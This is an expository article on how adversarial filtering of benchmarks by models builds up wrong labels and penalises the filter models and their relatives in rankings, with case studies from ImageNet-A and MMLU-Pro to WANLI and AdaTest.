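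Guo's volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could judge, with a 95% range of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole, so there is no measurable excess of wrong labels in the finished benchmark. This result is uncertain because the volunteer marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear, and counting them all as right or all as wrong gives a rate from 7% to 37%. ImageNet's own error rate is also lower, at 6.5%, for the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses. The best comparison would be with the raw downloads, but nobody has measured their error rate.

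Volkov and colleagues used a different method and reached a more critical view of ImageNet-A. On the 3,541 images where two strong models agreed with each other, the models contradicted the label 14.8% of the time. When the same models agreed on comparable ImageNet images, they were wrong 2.6% of the time. The difference between these rates implies at least 433 wrong labels, or 5.8% of the benchmark. This assumes the models are no more likely to share a mistake on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for images chosen to fool classifiers. Still, 5.8% is compatible with the volunteer's 10%. ImageNet-A has a fair number of wrong labels, but there is no good evidence that its filter increased their share.

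The filter is part of the reason. With only 200 possible answers, a classifier cannot confuse an object with any of the other 800 classes. In the table, this restriction cut the images kept from 6.9% to 2.3%, but the share of wrong labels among them hardly changed. The students' selection probably removed many of the remaining errors.

Models could not have done that selection. As judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together caught 68% of the wrong labels among filtered ImageNet images, but only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer found in ImageNet-A.

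### AdVQA: people write the questions and the key comes last

AdVQA is a set of questions about photographs, unrelated to the similarly named trivia set AdvQA. To build it, Sheng, Singh and colleagues showed crowdworkers an image and asked them to find a question that a live model would get wrong (*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, 2021). The model had won a 2020 contest on VQA v2, an ordinary dataset of questions about images. One question it got wrong was how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie.

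VQA v2 has ten human answers to each question, and Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. For example, when ten people were asked why an animal had a certain stripe, one answered "photoshop", and that became the official answer. About 19% of the answers in VQA v2 are disputed, but the share was 66% among the questions that six models all failed. The ImageNet curve predicted such figures to within 1.6 percentage points on average. AdVQA has a smaller share of disputed answers than VQA v2, at 10.5%, although these results had led Guo to expect a larger one.

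After seeing the result, Guo suggested that the checks had removed ambiguous questions. Two other workers, with a third to break ties, had judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the image was both necessary and sufficient for answering. Of the 33,074 successes the writers claimed, 28,522 passed. Sheng and colleagues also thought that writers may ask more specific questions when they have to decide on the spot whether a model has failed.

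The order of the steps also matters. An ImageNet filter relies on existing labels, so a wrong label can keep an image in the test. Sheng and colleagues had people judge the model's answer first, then collected ten new answers for each question as the key. A mistake in that key could not have helped a question pass the filter.

The filter model still scored lower because its own answers helped decide which questions were kept. It scored 10% on AdVQA, while a copy with the same design but a different random seed scored 27%, about the same as most other models. In Adversarial NLI, this penalty also affected other RoBERTa models.

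### What correction does to scores and rankings

ImageNet-Hard has many wrong labels, but they had little effect on the ranking of models. Guo rescored all 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half, counting an answer as correct only if ReImageNet's annotators had found that class in the picture. The old and new rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, meaning they ordered about 3.5% of pairs of models differently. No model in the top ten moved more than two places. The best model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained points but lost almost as many that it had received for naming objects that were not in the picture.

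The same model gained eight points under a more lenient rule, which adds the new labels but still accepts the old ones. So part of a large gain after a correction can come from more lenient scoring.

Correcting the labels didn't remove the disadvantage for CLIP, the model used to filter ImageNet-Hard. CLIP ranked last of 103 models with the original labels and only 98th with labels corrected across the whole benchmark, which still consists of images that CLIP failed on.

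Correcting labels can change conclusions about groups of models more than it changes the ranking. With the original labels, image–text models scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary ImageNet scores would predict, but with corrected labels they scored 2.1 points higher than predicted. However, judge models supplied many of those corrections. On the half with human corrections, the image–text models improved but stayed below the prediction.

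### Testing a filter before release

Guo recommends that benchmark makers first run their filter on images that people have already relabelled and publish the error rate among the images it keeps. Guo plans to release a tool, ScreenAudit, that will do this for ImageNet. If the maker knows only how strict the filter is and roughly how many wrong labels the pool has, the tool predicts the error rate from the curve. Its stated margin of four points comes from filters on ImageNet, so a maker with new images should first have people check a random sample of the images the filter kept. A filter that restricts the possible answers needs a second run with the full list.

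Test makers can also filter first and verify afterwards. Guo started with the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Of these, 42% had wrong labels, and only 444 had an original label that both relabellings confirmed as the only correct one. Another 36 classifiers, not used for filtering, averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444 and 79% on the whole validation set, so the verified images were still hard. The ranking changed more than on ImageNet-Hard, with one model moving eight places, but chance has a larger effect in a test of 444 images.

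### How far the result carries to text

The formula follows from counting, so it also applies to text. The curve is only an empirical pattern in image data, and it doesn't hold for some other image sets. Guo mentions a companion study of answer keys in text benchmarks, but it was still in preparation as of November 2026. The evidence for text so far is the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, lower agreement among annotators on some filtered datasets, and a few reviews of questions that nearly all models fail.

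Those reviews point to faults other than wrong keys. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), all 17 models failed 188 questions from finance exams, and 141 of those lacked information needed to answer them. On 41 questions, all 17 models chose the same wrong option. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all 12 models missed. One refers to a figure missing from the dataset. On another, every model would first assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. No clinician has ruled on these questions, so the models may be wrong.

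Models also fail questions that are labeled correctly. In three statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two questions with wrong answer keys in one exam and none in the other two. The remaining questions were hard, or depended on an image or another question.

Text benchmarks also inherit errors, as ImageNet-Hard did. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* traces some wrong answers in newer tests' keys to GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, whose answers the newer tests' makers reused without checking. Like that audit, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used patterns in models' answers to flag questions in nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, experts confirmed that 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

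The small effect on rankings may not hold for other tests. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, a post about the same work, reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after the flawed questions, at most 5% of the test, were corrected. Strong models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so a few wrong answer keys can change their order. The 103 image classifiers' scores were much further apart.

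None of these text studies compared the answer keys for questions that models failed with those for questions that models got right, so they cannot show how many wrong keys a filter adds. That comparison is also missing for Humanity's Last Exam.

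## MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard: what a filter panel does to rankings

Correcting the labels of ImageNet-Hard hardly changed the ranking of models, and CLIP, which had filtered the images, stayed close to last place. In Adversarial NLI, the model used to filter the first round scored zero on that round. Both benchmarks filtered with a single kind of model, while many newer text benchmarks use a panel of models. A panel spreads the harm across its members, but they still help select questions that they or related models may later be tested on.

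### AFLite and 18 filter models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran the first systematic test of what a filter does to a ranking. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from a finished dataset in repeated rounds:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
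2. Draw many random subsets of the training items. On each subset, fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the representation alone.
3. Let all the classifiers label the items they were not fitted on. An item's predictability score is the share of classifiers that give the recorded label.
4. Remove the items whose score reaches a set threshold, and repeat with the rest until a round removes only a few.

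The original version filtered a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test items. Phang and colleagues fitted the classifiers on training items only, so no test item influenced its own removal. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test items.

Each of 18 models served as the filter in turn, and all 18 were then evaluated on every filtered test. The tests came from four datasets: MNLI and SNLI, which cover natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and Social IQa, which contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The evaluated copy of each model came from a separate training run, so a filter model did not automatically score zero.

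Stronger filter models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, filtered the test, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would give 33%. Scores on the two sets of everyday questions fell much less.

The ranking also changed with the choice of filter model, even among models unrelated to the filter. Phang and colleagues offered two explanations. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining items may be so hard that most models are close to guessing, in which case a few lucky answers can move a model several places. The results fit the second explanation better. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45% and scrambled their order. On the everyday questions, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger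 models still tended to score higher.

Guessing cannot explain why the filter models fell in the rankings, however. A model usually fell several places on a test that its own base model had filtered, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall. None of them rose, although random shuffling would have moved some up.

AFLite also kept the items that people disagreed about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item. Agreement was very high on the items removed in the first round, but it fell steadily on the surviving items as the filter models became stronger. This resembles the build-up of wrong labels in the ImageNet filters, but low agreement can also mean that an item is ambiguous or easy to get wrong, and Phang and colleagues did not check which explanation applied. They suggested collecting more labels for such items and testing whether a model can predict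 how people's answers divide.

They also suggested combining several filter models so that no single one is penalized as much, but they did not test how much a panel would reduce the penalty. A panel would not solve the problem of disputed items, because every filter model selected them.

### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

In November 2026 Li, a researcher at Tulane University, worked out what one vote on a panel does to the voter's score. Take an invented panel of four models, A, B, C and D, that keeps an item if fewer than half of them solve it, meaning none or one. Model E is outside the panel. A and E are equally good, and each solves three of these six items:

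| Item | How many of B, C, D solve it | A | E | A on the panel | E in A's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fails | solves | kept | kept |
| 2 | 0 | solves | fails | kept | kept |
| 3 | 1 | fails | solves | **kept** | **removed** |
| 4 | 1 | solves | fails | **removed** | **kept** |
| 5 | 2 | solves | fails | removed | removed |
| 6 | 2 | fails | solves | removed | removed |

With A on the panel, the test consists of items 1, 2 and 3. A solves one of them (33%) and E solves two (67%). If E replaces A, the test consists of items 1, 2 and 4, and the scores are reversed. The two models are equally good, but whichever one is on the panel scores lower.

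A's vote matters only for items 3 and 4, where exactly one other member solves the item. In that situation the item stays if A fails it and goes if A solves it. Giving the seat to another model can therefore only take away items that A fails and bring in items that A solves, and both changes help A. Let n be the number of items kept when A votes. Of these, e would go if the outside model voted instead, and l new items would come in. If A's score on the resulting test is s, then A's vote has cost it

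(e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

None of these quantities can be negative, so the penalty can't be either. This holds for any panel, set of items and threshold, as long as the rule keeps items that few members solve and the votes and scores come from the same answers. In the example, n is 3, e and l are both 1, and s is two-thirds, so the penalty is one-third.

### From eight members to 96

The algebra gives the direction of the own-vote penalty but not its size, so Li measured the size from stored results on two benchmarks, without running any models. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks. Its makers produced a smaller version, BigCodeBench-Hard, partly by keeping tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option exam questions. To build MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, its makers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

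Li drew 100 random panels of each size and applied these rules. For each panel member, Li replaced the member with an outside model and recorded the member's score on the new test. Li then put the member back, replaced another member with the same outside model, and took the difference between the first member's two scores. This comparison is sensible because the outside model joins the panel either way and only the member's own vote differs.

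On BigCodeBench, the penalty was 4.07 percentage points with eight panel members and 0.39 points with 96. On MMLU, it was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 points with 64. By comparison, only 1.4 points separated the two best models in Zhai and colleagues' recheck of Humanity's Last Exam.

The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because a single vote decides fewer items. On BigCodeBench, the penalty times the number of members was always between 32 and 38, so each member of a panel of 20 should lose a little under two points. On MMLU, the same product rose from 39 with four members to 66 with 64 members, so adding members reduced the penalty less than on BigCodeBench.

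A model's penalty grows when related models are also on the panel. Larger random panels contain more models from the same line, such as several descendants of Llama 2, and these tend to fail the same items. With a 64-member panel on MMLU, a model lost about 1.0 point through its own vote and about 1.7 points when Li also counted its relatives' votes. The relatives' share of the penalty did not shrink as the panel grew.

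### Models and answers that never voted

The proof does not cover a model that answers again after the vote, as a filter model usually does when it takes the finished test. Li studied a version of this case with BigCodeBench, which presents every task both as a detailed description inside the code and as a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Eight-member panels voted with their answers to the detailed prompts, and Li then scored the members on their answers to the short ones. They still lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 on the answers used in the vote. About a third of the penalty carried over for panels of four to 64 members and with the formats swapped.

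That third probably reflects lasting weaknesses of the model, while the rest depends on the particular answers it gave. If so, rerunning a filter model before scoring it removes much, but not all, of the penalty. A rerun with the same prompt might preserve more than a third of the penalty, since the questions would be worded identically. Li could not test this because the archive holds only one run per model and format.

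Li also measured the effect on models that never voted but whose relatives did. For each of seven model lines, Li compared panels that had four of their eight models from that line with panels that kept one of the four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from other lines. Relative to unrelated models of similar ability, the line's non-voting models scored 0.66 points lower on tests from the panels with four of their relatives. The effect was clear for six lines, at 0.3 to 1.0 points, and uncertain for Mistral's. Li had decided in advance to call any effect under one point small.

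Even a small effect of this kind matters more than its size suggests, because the affected developer may not know about it. Developers can see whether their own model was on the panel, but they may miss its relatives, which may have other names. Different model lines have different strengths. A comparison of Llama and Qwen descendants matched on total score, which Li cites, found large differences between the two lines on more than a third of the items in five of six benchmarks. A panel dominated by one line will therefore tend to keep the items on which that line is weak.

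### MMLU-Pro and the descendants of Llama 2

MMLU-Pro's filter panel had eight models. Four were versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The others were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two versions of Yi-6B.

The makers did not publish the votes, so Li had to work backwards from the questions. In MMLU-Pro, 6,580 of the original MMLU questions are still recognisable. Li compared models' scores on these questions with their scores on all of MMLU, using stored results for five of the eight filter models, 79 descendants of the filter models, and 70 models not derived from any of the eight.

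On the retained questions, the five filter models scored on average 1.68 points lower than unrelated models of similar overall accuracy. Li drew 53,130 groups of five from comparable models that had not voted, and none showed so large a drop. Llama-2-13b lost 5.4 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.0, while Yi-6B gained about one. A gain is possible because the scored answers were not the ones used to filter the questions. The penalty is harder to detect when the questions have up to ten options, as they do in MMLU-Pro. There the filter models scored 1.57 points lower than expected, but about one in seven comparison groups did at least as badly.

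Among the filter models and the 70 unrelated models, 261 of 2,775 pairs swapped places between the full MMLU and the retained questions, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random sets of questions of the same size. Nearly all of the extra swaps involved models that were close to guessing. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on the full set all scored between 24% and 27% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, 7 of 595 pairs swapped, within the range of 1 to 8 for random sets. This supports the suggestion by Phang and colleagues that a hard filter changes rankings mainly by lowering models' scores to chance.

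Two nearly tied models can also swap places by chance. Li therefore counted a reversal as established only if each model was clearly ahead on one of the two sets, after allowing for the number of pairs tested. Li found none among the filter models and the unrelated models. Adding the 79 descendants produced 36 established reversals, and in every one the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b.

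Thirty-six is a small share of the 11,781 pairs tested, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. Li also compared the retained questions with random sets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct option. Of 770 pairs with one Llama-2-7b descendant and one unrelated model, 315 swapped order on the retained questions and only 34 to 44 did on the matched sets. Difficulty alone would not affect one model family so much more than others.

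The panel is the obvious explanation, but Li could not prove it was responsible. After the panel had filtered MMLU-Pro's questions, human reviewers removed some more, and the published test doesn't distinguish these from the ones the panel rejected. For the reviewers to be responsible instead, the questions they removed would have to be ones that happened to suit Llama 2's descendants, which seems unlikely. The matched sets were also slightly easier than the real one, so the comparison is not exact.

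The finding is reassuring for most uses of MMLU-Pro, because the models at the top of today's rankings are not descended from Llama 2 and do not score near chance. The benchmark could still mislead someone choosing between two small open models, especially if only one is descended from Llama 2.

BigCodeBench-Hard shows no sign of distorting the ranking of models. It keeps 148 of the full set's 1,140 tasks, and 935 of 11,628 pairs of models (8%) change order between the two sets. That is within the range for random sets of 148 tasks, which reorder between 615 and 975 pairs, and Li found no established reversals. The check is weak, because a one-point penalty amounts to only one or two of the 148 tasks, too few to distinguish from noise.

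Li describes the panel studies as exploratory. They cover only two benchmarks, and Li assigned models to lines by name without checking how their developers had trained them. The simulated panels were also drawn at random, whereas benchmark makers choose theirs, often from a few well-known developers. A real panel of eight could therefore be more concentrated than a typical random one and do more harm to a single line.

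### Separate filter models: FACTS

A benchmark's makers can avoid the own-vote penalty completely by not scoring the filter models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* for FACTS Parametric, a Google test of 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

The questions reflect what many users want to know, although the team picked the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a search engine to draft a provisional answer to each question, and the team kept only answers that a Wikipedia page supported. Five open-weight models then tried the questions without search, and the team discarded every question that any of them answered correctly. Three people checked each remaining question and its answer against the web, and they could correct or reject it.

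The published ranking covers 15 models that their developers sell through online services, and none of them was on the filter panel. Cheng and colleagues chose open-weight filter models to keep the two groups separate. A ranked model may still be related to a filter model, since some companies release both open and closed models. If Google's open Gemma models were on such a panel, they might put Gemini at a slight disadvantage. The leaderboard also accepts new models, and later descendants of the filter models would be in the same position as the descendants of Llama 2 on MMLU-Pro.

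Independent filter models may also be weaker than the models that take the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on FACTS Parametric when it was released, which leaves limited room for better models. Using independent filter models also doesn't fix wrong answer keys, so the test relies on the three human checkers to catch any errors in Gemini's provisional keys.

It also doesn't make the test neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer keys, marks the answers and came second in the ranking, so self-bias may have helped it. Cheng and colleagues found that a mixed panel of judge models from three companies produced the same ranking, which addresses possible bias in the marking but not in the choice of questions.

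FACTS Search, another part of the same leaderboard, ranks a model that was also used to filter its questions. It tests how well models use a search engine. Other Gemini models helped to filter some of the questions, and in the last step the team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. With search, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.0%, the lowest of the 15 models, although it came between second and ninth on the leaderboard's other three parts.

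That looks like an own-vote penalty, but it could have other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not take part in the last step, came 13th, so the Gemini 2.5 models may have been poor at using search. Whatever held back the older models did not keep the much better Gemini 3 Pro from coming first, with 83.8%. The team could settle the question by scoring all 15 models on the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had removed.

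### KMMMU: four filters and a second cut

Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, used one of the strictest filters. They collected 68,214 questions with images from Korean civil service, technical and other exams, and ran four models on them one after another. Each model removed the questions it answered correctly:

| Filter model | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 18,309 | 49,905 |
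| InternVL-3.5-38B | 8,390 | 41,515 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 18,368 | 23,147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19,681 | 3,466 |

*Counts from Lee and colleagues.*

Only 5% of the questions survived the filter, which removed a question if any of the four models answered it correctly. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so the filter removed many hard ones because a model guessed right. A four-option question so hard that all four models guessed independently would have only a 32% chance of surviving. MMLU-Pro's filter removes far fewer hard questions because of lucky guesses, since at least five of eight models must answer a question correctly before it is removed.

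A cut this severe also magnifies errors in the pool. If 1% of the original questions had a wrong key or a damaged image and half of those survived, the surviving faulty questions would make up about 10% of the finished test. The true figure may be much lower, because the keys came from official exams and five annotators compared the questions with the original documents before the filter ran. But rechecking the 3,466 survivors would take only a twentieth of the work of checking the whole pool, and it would cover the questions most likely to have errors.

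None of the four filter models appears in KMMMU's results, so no model's score on the main test was lowered by its own part in the filtering. Lee and colleagues then made a harder subset, KMMMU-Adv, from the 627 questions that three other models all missed. One of those three models, a large reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, scored 42.1% on the full test, the highest of any open-weight model. On KMMMU-Adv it scored 7.7%, the lowest of the 17 open-weight models.

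Lee and colleagues scored the open-weight models on KMMMU-Adv by reusing their answers from the full test, averaged over three runs. The Qwen model's scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs. One run at 0% and two at about 11.5% would produce that standard deviation and the model's average, so the three runs probably included the one used for its vote. Without that run, the model would still rank only 15th. Similarly, on BigCodeBench, new answers reduced the penalty but did not remove it.

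However, a model with a vote doesn't always fall in the rankings. Gemma 3 27B also helped to choose KMMMU-Adv, and it rose from 11th place on the full test to seventh on the subset. Its vote will have lowered its score, but stronger models had more correct answers to lose. All 17 models scored below 20% on the subset, so their order there is weak evidence of their ability. Lee and colleagues describe KMMMU-Adv as a stress test relative to the chosen models, not a neutral measure of difficulty.

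The commercial models that took KMMMU-Adv were much further apart, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 52.4% and GPT-5 scoring 30.6%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5, had voted on the subset, and two Gemini 2.5 models had filtered the full test. Li measured an effect of about a point on related models, and an effect of that size would explain little of the 22-point gap.

### When the filter keeps successes

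*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of whether models refuse harmful medical requests, kept a request only if at least two of five filter models refused it. Refusing earns a good score on this test, so the filter would tend to raise the filter models' scores, whereas filters usually lower them. The effect is not certain, because the finished test spreads each request over a longer conversation, and the filter did not use the models' answers in those conversations.

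Liu and colleagues looked for such an advantage in their own results by comparing 15 models from the five filter models' families with three unrelated models (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the unrelated models averaged 6.17. The Claude and GPT families scored about 8.8 each and Qwen scored 6.27, while Gemini and DeepSeek scored slightly below the unrelated models. The difference between the 15 models and the three was not statistically significant (p = 0.30), meaning that a difference at least this large would be fairly common by chance even if the groups were equally safe.

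That is weak evidence against a bias, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Three models are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and their alternative calculation put the filter families' advantage anywhere between 0.03 and 2.11 points. More importantly, the comparison does not show whether Claude and GPT models score well because they are safer, because their relatives chose the requests, or both. Liu and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered and took the test, scored below Claude Opus 4.1. But Opus may be the safer model, and both could have benefited from the filtering because they belong to the same line.

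Li's method of swapping one voter at a time would separate these explanations, since it compares a model with itself on two versions of the same test. The makers would need every filter model's result on every candidate item, and the evaluated models' results on the items the filter discarded. Li recommends that makers keep the item-level votes, name the panel members and their lines, and say whether the answers they score are the same ones they used as votes. Because MMLU-Pro's votes are missing, nobody can now say how many of its 36 reversals the panel caused.

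A maker who needs the strongest models as filters but also wants to rank them can also split the models by developer. Li describes an experiment by Zheng and Yang that used models from half of the developers to choose items and scored only models from the other half. With this split, no model takes a test it helped choose, although a related model from another developer might. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped would give every model a score, but the two halves would have taken different tests, so the maker would need shared items to compare them.

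## WANLI and annotation assistants: a model drafts and people edit

Strict filters such as KMMMU's waste most of the questions collected, and writing questions by trial and error, as for ANLI, is slow. Test makers can waste less by first finding where a model is weak and then having another model draft items that target the weakness, which people edit, answer or discard. Researchers built three such systems in 2021 and 2022. Their models are long out of date, but the studies recorded in unusual detail what people did with the drafts.

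### Drafted questions for writers who must fool a model

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave crowdworkers a tool called a generative annotation assistant. Each worker read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one. After highlighting an answer, the worker could press a button to get a draft question from BART, the writer model. The worker could accept the draft, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In some conditions the assistant also suggested the answer.

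In the adversarial conditions, a filter model called ELECTRA then tried to answer the question, and the worker earned a bonus if the model failed. Three other workers checked every question and answer.

The assistant could suggest the questions BART rated most probable, those on which ELECTRA was least confident, or those where ELECTRA's answer overlapped least with the highlighted answer. The last two options show the worker where ELECTRA is weak before the worker starts writing.

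The study had 20 conditions, with 2,000 checked questions in each. Seven of them show the main pattern:

| Bonus for fooling ELECTRA | Drafts shown | Seconds per question | Confirmed failures (%) | Minutes per confirmed failure | Score on hardest adversarial test | Score on 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 57.2 | 0.63 | 192 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| No | most probable | 37.5 | 0.62 | 145 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
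| No | ELECTRA fails | 55.6 | 4.02 | 29 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Yes | none | 61.5 | 1.86 | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Yes | ELECTRA fails | 63.9 | 6.30 | 21 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Yes | most probable, with answers | 38.5 | 5.63 | 16 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Yes | ELECTRA fails, with answers | 44.2 | 9.46 | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

*From Bartolo and colleagues. Times are medians. The last two columns give the F1 scores of a new ELECTRA model trained on each condition's questions. In the rows without a bonus, the assistant had learned from ordinary questions. In the rows with one, it had learned from questions written to fool earlier models.*

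Workers who were offered no bonus for fooling ELECTRA, but saw drafts that it failed, produced twice as many confirmed failures as workers who were offered the bonus and had no drafts. With the bonus, drafts and suggested answers, the time per confirmed failure fell from 81 minutes to 11. At those rates, writing a test of 1,000 confirmed failures would take about 190 hours instead of 1,350.

Bartolo and colleagues report a speed-up of over 30% and a fivefold rise in the failure rate, but the largest gains on each measure came from different conditions. The condition in the last row of the table comes close to combining them, with a 28% speed-up and five times as many failures.

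Even there, fewer than 10% of the questions ended up as confirmed failures. Some drafts probably looked hard only because they were faulty, and became easy once a worker corrected them.

Training on the assisted questions raised scores on the hardest adversarial test by up to 3.8 points. Some of that gain may reflect a shared style, because the test comes from the same collection as the questions used to train the best assistants. But on the average of 12 datasets, the questions that people wrote against ELECTRA without drafts gave the best result of all 20 conditions. When the researchers mixed in 2,000 ordinary questions, two of the assisted conditions slightly overtook the unassisted one.

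### WANLI: new items where a trained model wavers

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) looked for weak spots in an existing dataset, MNLI. They trained RoBERTa on it in five passes and recorded after each pass how much probability the model gave to each item's correct label. This probability stays high for easy items, stays low for some others, and swings up and down for a third group. They took the quarter of the items with the largest swings as their starting points, rather than the items the model always gets wrong, which would have included more mislabeled ones.

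For each starting item, Liu and colleagues found the four items with the same label whose RoBERTa representations were most similar to its own. The items in a group often share a pattern of reasoning. In one group, an item's premise gives a 5% probability that a part will be free of defects, and its hypothesis gives a 95% chance of a defect. Liu and colleagues showed each group to GPT-3 and asked for new items of the same kind. From this group, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

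| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| MNLI items on which RoBERTa wavered most | 98,176 |
| Usable drafts from GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| Left after removing copies and other obvious failures | 287,241 |
| Drafts on which RoBERTa wavered most | 143,619 |
| Drafts that people reviewed | 118,724 |
| Items in WANLI | 107,885 |

*Counts from Liu and colleagues.*

The filter in the fourth row had to work without answer keys, since nobody had labelled the drafts yet. Liu and colleagues ran the five saved versions of RoBERTa on each draft and calculated

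σ = max over labels y of SD(p₁(y), …, p₅(y))

where p₁(y) is the probability that the first version gives to label y, and SD is the standard deviation. If the five versions give "entailment" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3, the standard deviation for that label is 0.23. If they all stay near 0.95, it is close to zero. The score is only a rough guide to how much the model would waver if it trained on the item. In a check on MNLI items, the correlation between the two was 0.53.

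Two crowdworkers then reviewed each draft. They could discard it, revise it or leave it alone, and they chose the label themselves. Liu and colleagues dropped an item if either worker discarded it, and kept a revision only if both workers had revised the item. In pilots, workers with more freedom had often rewritten the drafts into simpler sentences with the same label-revealing patterns as older datasets. Revised versions make up 3.5% of the items in WANLI. Individual workers must have revised a larger share, because Liu and colleagues did not keep revisions that only one worker made.

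Drafting cost $678. At 12 cents per review, having two workers review each example cost about $28,500, so nearly all the money still went to people.

RoBERTa was more accurate on all eight outside tests when trained on WANLI than when trained on MNLI, a dataset almost four times as large. Its accuracy rose from 78% to 89% on HANS, a test of misleading word overlap, and from 32% to 41% on Adversarial NLI. On MNLI itself, it fell from 90% to 80%.

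WANLI also has 5,000 test items, and these are less reliable than the training results suggest. When the two workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one at random. The workers' agreement on unrevised items, a Cohen's κ of 0.60, implies that they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. If a perfect model matches the randomly chosen label on half of the disputed items, it will score about 88%. More votes might not have settled many of these labels, since two of the researchers labelled 80 of the disputed items themselves and agreed on only 49%. The label for one such item depends on whether "almost half" contradicts "not half".

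In WANLI, as in AdVQA, people assigned the correct answers after the model had selected the items, which gave the dataset some protection against wrong answers. But a model's predictions may vary because a sentence is ambiguous, and the filter would tend to select such sentences.

### AdaTest: a person steers towards failures

WANLI runs once, from start to finish. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, put the person inside a fast loop. In their tool, AdaTest, a test is an input with an expectation, such as "a sentiment classifier should not call this sentence negative". The user sorts tests into a tree of topics and works on one topic at a time:

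1. The tool puts about seven of the topic's tests into a prompt for GPT-3, with those closest to failure usually placed last, where they influence the output most.
2. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 new tests.
3. The tool runs them on the target model and sorts them by how badly the model fails.
4. The user looks at the top few, accepts the valid ones and may move them into new subtopics.
5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

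In this way, a user can reach a failure in small steps. One user began with "This is not good", which the classifier gave a 0% probability of being positive. That probability rose to 28% for a similar complaint about pizza, 60% for one about Thai escargot, and 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Selecting tests by failure also turns up bad ones. In one round, GPT-3 proposed a test in which the classifier should not call "I am tired of being silenced" negative. The classifier called it negative, which was correct. The user has to notice that the expectation is wrong and leave the test out.

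Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, a tool from a 2020 paper for writing tests from sentence templates. CheckList was a strong baseline, since practitioners using it had found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. Ten people with a background in machine learning spent eight minutes on each of eight tasks. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. On some of the same topics, the same classifier failed 4% or none of the published CheckList tests.

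A second study had 24 people without technical training look for harmless political statements that a moderation model would call toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface like Dynabench's. But they always used AdaTest second, after some practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that this practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold advantage.

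In the same study, half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each also wrote tests while posing as someone from the other side. Reviewers from the side being portrayed were twice as likely to say they might post a statement when its writer really belonged to that side. So an editor may accept plausible drafts about a group without knowing how its members talk.

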